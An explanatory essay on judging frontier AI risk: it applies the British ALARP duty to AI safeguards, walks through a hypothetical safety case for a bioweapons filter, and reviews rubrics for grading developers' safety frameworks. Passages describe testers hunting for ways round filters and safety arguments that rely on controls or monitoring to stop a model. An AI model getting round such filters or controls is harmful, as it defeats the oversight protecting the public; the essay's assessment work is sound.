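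The blog post *marginal risk is bs* attacks marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A commenter replied that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. The author disagreed and began an example with three developers. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 99.2 per cent. If one developer stops, that chance falls only to 96 per cent, so each can truthfully say that it adds about three percentage points, roughly one-thirtieth of the total. If all three stopped, the risk from them would disappear.

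An assessor who checked each developer separately could confirm all three statements without showing that anyone should tolerate the result. A developer that matches its baseline can also stop there, even if one more cheap safeguard would halve the risk. The British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable would require the developer to add that safeguard.

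## Requiring risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable

An assessor can also ask what more the developer could have done to reduce the risk, and whether it had a good enough reason for not doing it. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a coal mine, English judges decided how good that reason must be.

Edwards, a miner, died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. The Coal Board argued that propping up every road in its mines would cost too much. But many roads needed no extra support, and timber already held up half of the section that collapsed. Making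 the rest of that section safe would have cost little compared with the danger to miners' lives.

Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" means less than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. British inspectors call a risk that passes this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

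HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under the ALARP test, it must adopt the measure unless the costs are far greater than the benefits, and it has to prove that they are. If an AI assessor borrowed this rule, the burden would be on the developer to show that a missing safeguard wasn't worth having.

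### The order inspectors follow

Inspectors rarely begin with a calculation. HSE's guidance sets out roughly this order:

1. Find the relevant good practice and check that the company follows it. This is the minimum.
2. If good practice doesn't fully cover the hazard, ask what else would reduce the risk.
3. Presume that the company will adopt each further measure unless it can show gross disproportion. Common sense and professional judgement are often enough to decide this.
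4. If the answer is still unclear, as it often is with dangerous industries and new technology, compare the costs and benefits in money.

In HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), "good practice" means a standard that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. Before recognising one, HSE considers the risks, the costs and what is technically feasible. It also requires the standard to be clearly specified and to favour removing a hazard over relying on people to follow procedures. A company that follows such a standard usually doesn't need to calculate the costs and benefits itself, because HSE has already weighed them.

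For a novel hazard, good practice is only a starting point. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide for nuclear inspectors, reduces the rest of the test to two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it do it? Lost profit counts as part of the sacrifice, for example if a power station has to shut down while engineers fit a new valve. But if the station was going to shut down anyway, the owner may count only the profit lost on the extra days. The standard is the same whether or not the company can afford the measure.

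The company can use a cost-benefit analysis to support its case, but the analysis can't be its only argument and can't justify dropping good practice.

### Pricing a safeguard

Suppose an event that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard would halve that chance for two years. The calculation goes like this:

1. The safeguard lowers the yearly chance by 1 in 20,000, or 1 in 10,000 over the two years.
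2. Multiplying by 1,000 deaths gives 0.1 expected lives saved.
3. At £2 million a life, the benefit is worth £200,000.
4. If costs become grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the company must adopt the safeguard if it costs less than £2 million.

The £2 million is a round figure. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, used about £1.65 million in 2008.

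The factor of ten is less firmly based. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross, and HSE has no formula for it. At the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested a factor of up to three for workers and, for the public, about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is high. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major industrial hazards, uses similar figures, with a factor of at least ten where a risk is close to unacceptable.

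If the same event would kill a million people, the safeguard saves 100 expected lives and the company must spend up to £2 billion. The result also depends on the probability:

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Most the company must spend, 1,000 deaths | Most the company must spend, 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £200 million | £200 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2 million | £2 billion |
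| 1 in 1,000,000 | £20,000 | £20 million |

Suppose a safeguard against the larger disaster costs £100 million. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million, the company must adopt the safeguard on the first estimate but not on the second. The second expert might also say that a risk this low calls for a factor of two instead of ten, which would cut the £20 million in the table to £4 million.

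The assessor only has to judge whether the yearly chance is above 1 in 200,000, the point at which the safeguard becomes compulsory. Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even that judgement. The top of SaferAI's range for the damage from one kind of ransomware attack was about 200 times the bottom. Dividing the £2 billion limit by 200 would reduce it to £10 million.

HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it expects companies to show how their results change with the assumptions. If there is good reason to think that serious harm could occur, and the science is too uncertain to rule out a measure on cost, HSE applies the precautionary principle, which means the company should adopt measures that seem reasonable on their face. When many people could die at once, HSE also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability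 of failure. A developer therefore couldn't reject a safeguard just because nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is.

### What counts as good practice in AI

The nearest thing to a list of common practice in AI is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the safety frameworks of 12 developers, updated in December 2025. METR counted how many contained each of nine elements, including these:

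| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

These counts don't establish good practice in HSE's sense, because METR counted what companies had written, which may differ from what they did. Companies can also promise very different things under the same heading. All 12 frameworks include safeguards on released models, but Anthropic's at the time set seven requirements for its stricter standard, including having testers with realistic resources attack the safeguards and quickly fixing any vulnerabilities they found. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised "appropriate guardrails", which HSE could not recognise as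 good practice because the promise isn't clearly specified.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, safeguards are adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm "to an acceptable level", so an assessor still has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

Counting the frameworks that include a practice can't settle whether it is good practice. Only seven cover testing for a model's full abilities, but a test that misses some of those abilities may leave a developer with safeguards that are too weak. The EU Code requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods for this testing. British inspectors give the most weight to codes that a regulator has approved, then to regulators' own guidance, and less to industry documents and unwritten custom. By that ranking, the Code is a better source of good practice than what most companies do.

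HSE also does not require a high standard just because a few firms have adopted it. Those firms' practice still shows that a measure is possible and roughly what it costs. If one developer pays hackers to find holes in its filters, an assessor can ask another developer why it doesn't.

An assessor could easily have asked the same question about the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off, without estimating the chance of a pandemic. Anthropic already ran the filters elsewhere, so it would have had to show that the cost of extending them to those platforms was grossly disproportionate. The British duty covers only reasonably foreseeable risks, but Anthropic could hardly have argued that misuse was unforeseeable, because its own risk report described how people might misuse the model.

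The test doesn't entirely avoid the problem of choosing a baseline. If half of the attackers can use a rival's unfiltered model instead, the developer's filter does half as much good, and the most the developer would have to spend on it also halves. But the test would still require a cheap filter, whereas a test of marginal risk that used the rival's model as the baseline would not.

### Whether delay is a measure

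Asquith counted time as part of the sacrifice, so the ALARP test can in principle require a developer to wait. Developers have accepted this idea in writing. Microsoft, for example, promises in its framework to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Most such promises apply only after other safeguards have failed.

Anthropic has gone further. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve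 the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. It also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models, some of them to alignment. No incident had prompted the delay.

This shows that a leading developer can wait six weeks, but not that six weeks is enough or that every other developer must do the same. To judge the length of the wait, an assessor would need to know how much the extra work reduces the risk.

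Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model trained on schedule would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills a million people, and that it will be in use for two years. The expected toll is 200 deaths. If each life is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is ten, removing the whole risk would justify spending £4 billion. If a six-week delay costs £300 million in lost profit, the company must accept it if the work done in that time removes at least 7.5 per cent of the risk. Another six weeks at the same cost would have to remove a further 7.5 per cent of the original risk. The assessor can therefore ask what the staff would do with the extra weeks and why it would help, since a delay in which nobody improved anything would mostly postpone the risk.

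The harder question is whether the company may take into account what its rivals do in the meantime. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that pausing alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because the laboratory that paused would fall behind without making the world much safer. It proposes that laboratories in several countries pause together, with checks that they have done so.

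British nuclear inspectors would exclude much of this argument. ONR allows a company to weigh only risks and sacrifices that belong to its own operations or that it can influence. ONR also believes it has no authority to consider national aims such as defence or "keeping the lights on". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fear that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first as one reason against stopping altogether. By analogy, that fear would be a matter for the government.

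That rule works in the nuclear industry because every British operator has the same duty, and a delay at one reactor doesn't make another more dangerous. In AI, it could require a careful company to wait while a careless one overtook it. An assessor applying the rule could also overlook patients who would benefit from earlier medical advances. In the invented example, removing 7.5 per cent of the risk saves an expected 15 lives, and a six-week delay to a major new treatment might lose more lives than that. An assessor who leaves these effects out should state that the verdict covers only the company's own risks. If a regulator imposed the duty on all developers at once, the concern about domestic rivals would weaken, but the concerns about foreign rivals and patients would remain.

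### Objections to using the test for AI

In the industries that developed it, ALARP works together with an upper limit, above which a risk is intolerable. HSE's limit for chemical sites allowed an accident that kills 1,000 or more people to happen at most once in 100,000 years. The risk in the worked example is ten times that limit without the safeguard and five times the limit with it. Above the limit, HSE's withdrawn guidance required companies to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, and didn't apply the test of gross disproportion. An inspector using that limit would not have let the owner stop at £2 million.

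AI has no agreed limit on acceptable risk, so a developer could adopt every reasonable safeguard and still leave a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing everyone. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation acknowledges that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable.

But the test can still show that a mitigation is inadequate. The duty to reduce a risk applies whether or not the risk is tolerable, and judges were enforcing it 39 years before HSE published its limits on tolerable risk. An assessor can therefore find against a developer that has left out an effective safeguard and can't justify the omission, even without knowing the limit. If the developer has left nothing out, the assessor can report that, but can't conclude that society should accept the remaining risk.

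Another objection is that good practice in a young industry may be poor. HSE trusts good practice because it has examined it. In AI, companies have mostly decided for themselves what is normal, and they all save money if the standard is low. Ziosi and colleagues found that there is no stable scientific consensus about the most capable AI, and that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management or may even undermine it.

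This is a good reason not to stop at the first step of the inspectors' order, and HSE and ONR wouldn't stop there with a new technology either. An assessor can then ask what more the developer could do and look for answers outside the industry, such as reactor designers' use of backups that don't share a power supply. This takes more judgement than checking a list, so two assessors may reach different verdicts. They can reduce the disagreement by publishing the measures they considered and the developer's reason for rejecting each one.

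The calculation also gives little help in choosing between measures when everyone might die, because it can then justify almost any cost. Suppose a safeguard halves a yearly chance of extinction for two years, with the same price and factor as before. With eight billion deaths, a 1 in 10,000 chance would justify spending up to £16 trillion, and even a one in a billion chance would justify £160 million. If the assessor also counted the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's estimate, the one in a billion chance would justify £2,000 trillion, many times what the world produces in a year. (ONR expects nuclear operators to protect future generations as well as the present one, but it is concerned with people who will live with the hazard, not with people who might never be born.) Somebody could use the calculation to demand that all AI development stop because of a barely conceivable catastrophe.

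The money values were never meant for such cases. At £2 million each, eight billion lives would be worth more than a century of the world's output, which no society could pay. British inspectors also wouldn't let a calculation alone decide for or against a measure. They would want a plausible account of how the disaster could happen and evidence that the measure would make it less likely, and a one in a billion estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000 provides neither.

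For safeguards that do have such evidence, the huge totals are less of a problem. An assessor can reject a developer's complaint that a £5 million filter is too expensive without deciding whether preventing extinction is worth £160 million or £16 trillion. The developer would do better to argue that the filter doesn't work, or that it blocks so much legitimate research that the harm outweighs the protection, both of which the assessor can check.

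## Testing the argument in a safety case

A developer that says its filter works well enough has to explain why. Several dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. The company writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and somebody with authority, such as a regulator or the company's board, makes the decision. They should all assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

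### A safety case for one filter

In a hypothetical safety case for a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the top claim is that the model, with the filter in use, doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of helping a non-expert make such a weapon. Three sub-claims support the top claim. Each has evidence and a warrant, which is the reason to think the evidence supports the sub-claim.

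| Sub-claim | Evidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| The filter screens every conversation with the model | Logs from each platform where people can use the model | The list of platforms is complete |
| The filter stops at least 99 in 100 dangerous requests | It let through 9 of 3,000 test requests | The test requests resemble those of a real attacker |
| The company closes any new way round the filter within a week | It closed each of the last 12 within six days | Future holes will be no harder to find and fix |

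One more warrant connects the sub-claims to the top claim. A non-expert would need dozens of answers over several weeks, so hardly anyone could collect enough, and the remaining risk is acceptable.

Reviewers can question warrants more easily when they are written down. For example, a reviewer can ask whether the ten platforms that supplied logs are the only ones. If there is an eleventh, the logs are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had overlooked such a platform.

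Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In claims-arguments-evidence notation, each box is a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, uses this structure in its example. In goal-structuring notation, a claim is called a "goal", the way of dividing it into smaller goals is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Extra boxes hold the context and assumptions. The filter case would have much the same shape in either notation.

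### What the standards require

Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a guide for its equipment projects, lists the minimum evidence. For example, the case must show that the safety requirements came from a thorough analysis and match the system as built, that the system meets those requirements or something compensates for any it doesn't meet, and that people in key roles were competent.

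A contractor can write the argument but can't decide whether the risk is tolerable. The Ministry of Defence's standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), reserves that decision for "accountable persons". The ministry's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* gives the decision to the duty holder, the person responsible for the risk, who may weigh the risk against the system's military benefits.

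The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 covers assurance cases, which include safety cases as well as arguments about security and other properties. Its second part requires an assurance case to include a top claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirements for their quality. Whoever uses the standard chooses the top claim and therefore the limit on risk.

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, gives assessors criteria for judging whether a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. It requires some items, such as a hazard log, but lets the company choose most of its methods. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets neither acceptable levels of risk nor pass/fail criteria for safety, so the company or a regulator has to supply them. Koopman and Widen argue that no single figure would be enough, because an acceptably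 safe vehicle must compare well with human drivers overall and also avoid driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet that halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians could fail their test.

### How a reviewer works through the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, had seen engineers struggle to apply safety cases to machine learning. They proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and developed it in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). They write mostly for developers, but an assessor can use the method to review a finished case.

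The reviewer first checks which version of the model and filter the case covers, who can use them, and how long the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. The filter case would not cover a downloadable version of the model, because users could remove the filter.

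The reviewer next tests each inference by supposing that all the sub-claims and the warrant are true, and asking whether the claim above them could still be false. In the filter case it could, because a thief might copy the model and run it without a filter. The developer would have to add a fourth sub-claim about security against theft. Bloomfield and Rushby reject any step whose sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, because whatever the sub-claims leave out may be dangerous.

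Evidence needs a different test. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what somebody measured from what the measurement is supposed to show, and ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose hackers spend a month attacking the filter and find no general way round it. If the filter is sound, they would find nothing 95 per cent of the time. If it has a serious hole, they might still find nothing 60 per cent of the time. An assessor who was 50 per cent confident in the filter before the test should be only 61 per cent confident afterwards. If the hackers missed such holes just 10 per cent of the time, that confidence should rise to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but a developer could estimate how often hackers miss serious holes by secretly weakening the filter and seeing whether they noticed.

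The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three types, each of which could affect the filter case:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. Somebody finds a way round the filter that has been on sale for a month, so the company doesn't always close holes within a week.
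- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The people who marked the 3,000 tests counted some partial answers as refusals.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The tests used simple questions, and a real attacker would disguise them.

Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of searching for defeaters, first by the team that wrote the case, then by colleagues who had no part in it, and finally by outsiders. The team can imagine that the case has already failed and ask why, or use a checklist. One item on the list is equivocation, where a word changes meaning partway through the argument. For example, "uplift", the help that a model gives an attacker, might have a strict meaning in the top claim and a looser one in the evidence. Language models can also suggest defeaters, a use that *CoDefeater* (2024) explores.

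Each defeater has to be resolved. If investigation confirms it, the developer has to change the argument or the system. If investigation refutes it, the reviewer dismisses it and keeps a record for the next person with the same doubt. The developer may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt if its effect is small enough. Until one of these happens, the claim it affects and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported. A single open question about the list of platforms would therefore hold up the whole filter case, though it wouldn't prove the filter unsafe.

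Finally, the reviewer judges the doubts that remain. One day of missing logs from a small platform might not matter, but a hundred such gaps might. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) requires the risk from a residual doubt to fall below a "threshold for concern", individually and together with similar doubts. Somebody has to set that threshold, so the question of how much risk to tolerate arises here as well as in the top claim.

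Assessors also can't quantify some doubts. Barrett and colleagues considered a developer that can't test whether its model could carry out a new kind of cyberattack, since nobody knows what the attack would look like. The developer promises instead to watch for such attacks after release. If assessors doubt that the monitoring would work, the method requires them to estimate the harm from missing an attack nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing that society could withstand the attack, but don't work out how.

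Bloomfield and Rushby would end the review when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They call such a case "indefeasible". This standard is hard to meet for AI because they also say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. An assessor can get reasonably close to that understanding for the filter's logs and repair times, but not for a large language model.

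### How confidence falls as claims multiply

A reviewer may accept every step and still have a little doubt about each. Barrett and colleagues asked how much doubt this leaves about the conclusion. They compare confidence in the conclusion to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster is right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95 per cent confident in the forecast, whatever it predicts. An assessor can likewise be 95 per cent confident in a claim that is itself about a probability.

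They tried this on part of an invented safety case. Its claim was that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. It had three sub-claims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five more days.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

For the third, the evidence was a successful test of the emergency procedure. The defeater was evidence that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure.

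With made-up probabilities for the evidence and warrants, confidence in the three sub-claims came to 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Multiplying them gives about 22 per cent, and any doubt about the warrant for the last step would lower that further. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which here are 52, 19 and 44 per cent. They total 115 per cent, and because this is more than 100, the method gives no confidence.

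The argument had seven parts that needed a probability: three pieces of evidence, their three warrants and the warrant for the last step. The filter case has the same seven. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, an assessor would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each part. Larger arguments are more demanding still. If all the parts must be true and are independent, confidence falls like this:

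| Number of parts | 99% confidence in each | 95% in each | 90% in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 7 | 93% | 70% | 48% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent confidence in claims about future attackers. Confidence of 95 per cent in the conclusion would also be too low to establish a risk below one in ten million a year, unless the risk would be below two in a million a year if the argument were wrong.

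The multiplication can also be unfair to a careful developer. Splitting one vague claim into five precise ones makes an argument easier to check, but it lowers the result unless the assessor's confidence in each part rises. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending multiplication for general use, although they had proposed it themselves. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims fit together. For three sub-claims with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence, the results vary widely:

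| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three must be true, and their doubts may add up | At least 55% |
| All three must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal and separate part of the danger | 85% |
| They all deal with the same doubts, so only the strongest counts | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion in an independent way | 99.7% |

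A developer has an obvious reason to prefer the last row. The assessor should ask what would happen if one sub-claim were false. If the filter doesn't cover all the platforms, fast repairs won't help, so the filter case belongs in one of the first two rows. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion about Barrett and colleagues' example, where each stage depends on the one before. Multiplying the confidences in the stages is the right method there, provided each is conditional on the earlier stages having worked.

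Two separate arguments for the same claim can greatly increase confidence in it. If one gives 95 per cent confidence and the other 90 per cent, and they are independent, the remaining doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. But if the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that they are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula reduces the combined confidence to about 90 per cent. That is lower than the first argument gave alone, which makes little sense, since a second argument shouldn't weaken the first. The assessor would do better to rely on the stronger argument alone.

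The inputs are another problem, because experts have to estimate them. Barrett and colleagues propose having several language models play the experts, so that others can repeat the exercise. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and SaferAI's simulated experts gave much lower estimates of some quantities than its human experts did. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values. They use the numbers to compare arguments and to see where more evidence would help most. In the seven-day example, more evidence about the monitoring would help most.

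An assessor who already has confidence in a safety argument can also infer more from the same test results. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. If good engineering evidence had already made the assessor 95 per cent confident that the system had no critical faults, the assessor could expect about 10,000 more hours from the same record. This helps to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software that nobody could test for a billion hours. They need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, and can then build on the growing record. AI developers can carry less of their record forward because they replace their models so often.

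### Safety cases for AI since 2024

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. They expected developers to need the arguments later in this list as models became more capable.

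Later that year, Buhl and colleagues described how a safety case would add to a developer's safety framework. A framework covers all of a company's most capable models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. The safety case has to show that the company followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why a model below a capability threshold is safe enough to release. If developers did this consistently, they would have to explain how capability relates to harm, which is usually missing from their thresholds.

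Goemans and colleagues, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, then wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", had two parts. The first was that the model would not give attackers significant help with known kinds of attack, even without safeguards, and the second was that it posed no risk of new kinds. The template listed eight defeaters and suggested how a developer might deal with many of them. Barrett and colleagues built their seven-day example from the second part of the claim.

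Inability arguments have become harder to make since then. For a model like Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could not show to be below its threshold, the argument has to rely more on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), whose lead author is also Clymer, shows how that could work. A hypothetical developer pays testers to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It then estimates how many real attackers would give up rather than make that effort, and how much risk is left.

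Developers have also adopted parts of the approach under other names. Anthropic's risk reports, which outside reviewers have begun to examine, and the EU Code's Model Reports must both justify a judgement about risk. Neither has to state every inference and warrant, so a reviewer may have to reconstruct the missing ones before testing them.

### The Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot duct. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. People had assumed that the aircraft was safe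 because the type had flown for 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and QinetiQ had supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule on open defeaters would have stopped that case, because with so many hazards unresolved, the top claim would have counted as unsupported. But someone would have had to apply the rule, and the adviser responsible for checking the work hadn't read it. An assessor of an AI developer should therefore report what they read and tested, as well as what they concluded.

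Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe. Because the people who write a safety case have to show that a system is safe, they may collect favourable evidence without seriously looking for unfavourable evidence. Leveson wanted analysts to try instead to show that the system was unsafe.

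The search for defeaters is largely a response to this criticism. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer and the reviewer to a prosecutor, whose opposite biases should roughly cancel out. They mention an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong urge to confirm that the system was safe.

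But the comparison assumes that the two sides are roughly equal and that a judge decides between them. A developer may have a large team and all the data, while an outside reviewer has a few weeks and a selection of documents. Often the developer also makes the final decision. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the equipment write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that everything was safe.

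### Do safety cases catch faults?

Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. Evidence is hard to get because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare, and because companies that use safety cases differ from others in many ways. Reviewers missed a fatal danger in the Nimrod and found one in the missile system that its developers had overlooked, but two examples don't show how often either happens. A more informative test would be to plant faults in realistic safety cases and count how many the reviewers find.

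There is more evidence about methods of calculating confidence in a safety argument, and much of it is unfavourable. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 of these methods and found that all could produce implausible results. In one example, reducing an analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90 to 86 per cent. An assessor who used that method might have approved a safety case like the Nimrod's.

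Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would multiply the two figures, so confidence in safety would fall almost to zero. They add that they would have rejected the case before calculating anything, because nobody could accept a list that was almost certainly incomplete. The reply is convincing for this example, but it comes from the method's inventors, and handling their critics' examples doesn't show that the method can predict which real systems will fail.

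Many engineers are sceptical of such numbers too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a detailed judgement about evidence to a single figure.

A simpler alternative is to score the developer on how many defeaters it has resolved, for example eight out of ten. The score doesn't show how serious the remaining two are. A developer could also raise 90 trivial defeaters and resolve them all, which would improve the score to 98 out of 100 without making anything safer. An assessor can learn more from the list of unresolved defeaters than from the score.

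### Where the top claim gets its limit

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They offer this limit only as an illustration, and nothing in the rest of their argument supports that figure over another. For the same number of deaths, this limit is 100 times stricter than the British one for chemical sites and 100 times looser than the Dutch one.

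Suppose a reviewer tests every step of a safety case, resolves every defeater and agrees that the yearly risk of such an event is about one in a million. On the same evidence and reasoning, the case would pass under the British limit and fail under the other two. The reviewer can replace the word "acceptable" in the top claim with a figure and report that the argument supports the revised claim. Under the British defence standard, an accountable official would then decide whether to tolerate that risk. There is no such official for an AI developer's safety case, so the developer makes the decision itself unless a regulator intervenes.

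## Scoring safety frameworks against published criteria

An assessor outside a company may never see a safety case, but can usually read the company's safety framework. The assessor can judge the framework by considering how well the company would manage its risks if it kept every promise in the document, without having to estimate how large those risks are.

### The 2024 rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, made an early proposal for doing this. They set out seven criteria in three groups:

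| What the grader judges | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness: would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence: will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff who carry it out |
| Assurance: can outsiders check the first two? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. To judge robustness, for example, the grader looks for safety margins, overlapping methods, stress tests and regular revisions. The grader then gives the framework a grade from A to F on each criterion. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. An F means almost every part needs work.

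The rubric comes with three suggested grading methods. In a survey, independent experts fill in grades separately. In a Delphi study, they also see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them at a workshop and may then change their grades. In an audit, graders see confidential documents and interview staff. A survey is the cheapest. An audit best shows whether the company has the people and money to keep its promises, but it works only if the company cooperates.

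Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. Suppose a framework gets an F for credibility and robustness, the two effectiveness criteria, and an A for everything else. If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, the average is 3.6, between a B and a C, even though the framework probably wouldn't keep risks down. One alternative they mention is to multiply the scores for the three groups of criteria, so that a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero.

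To grade credibility under the rubric, an expert has to judge how likely a framework is to keep risks "to an acceptable level", but the rubric doesn't define that level. Two experts could agree about all the evidence and still give a B and an E because one tolerates more risk.

### Twelve companies and 65 criteria

SaferAI published a much more detailed evaluation in December 2025 and has since revised it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Four categories count for 25 per cent each: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

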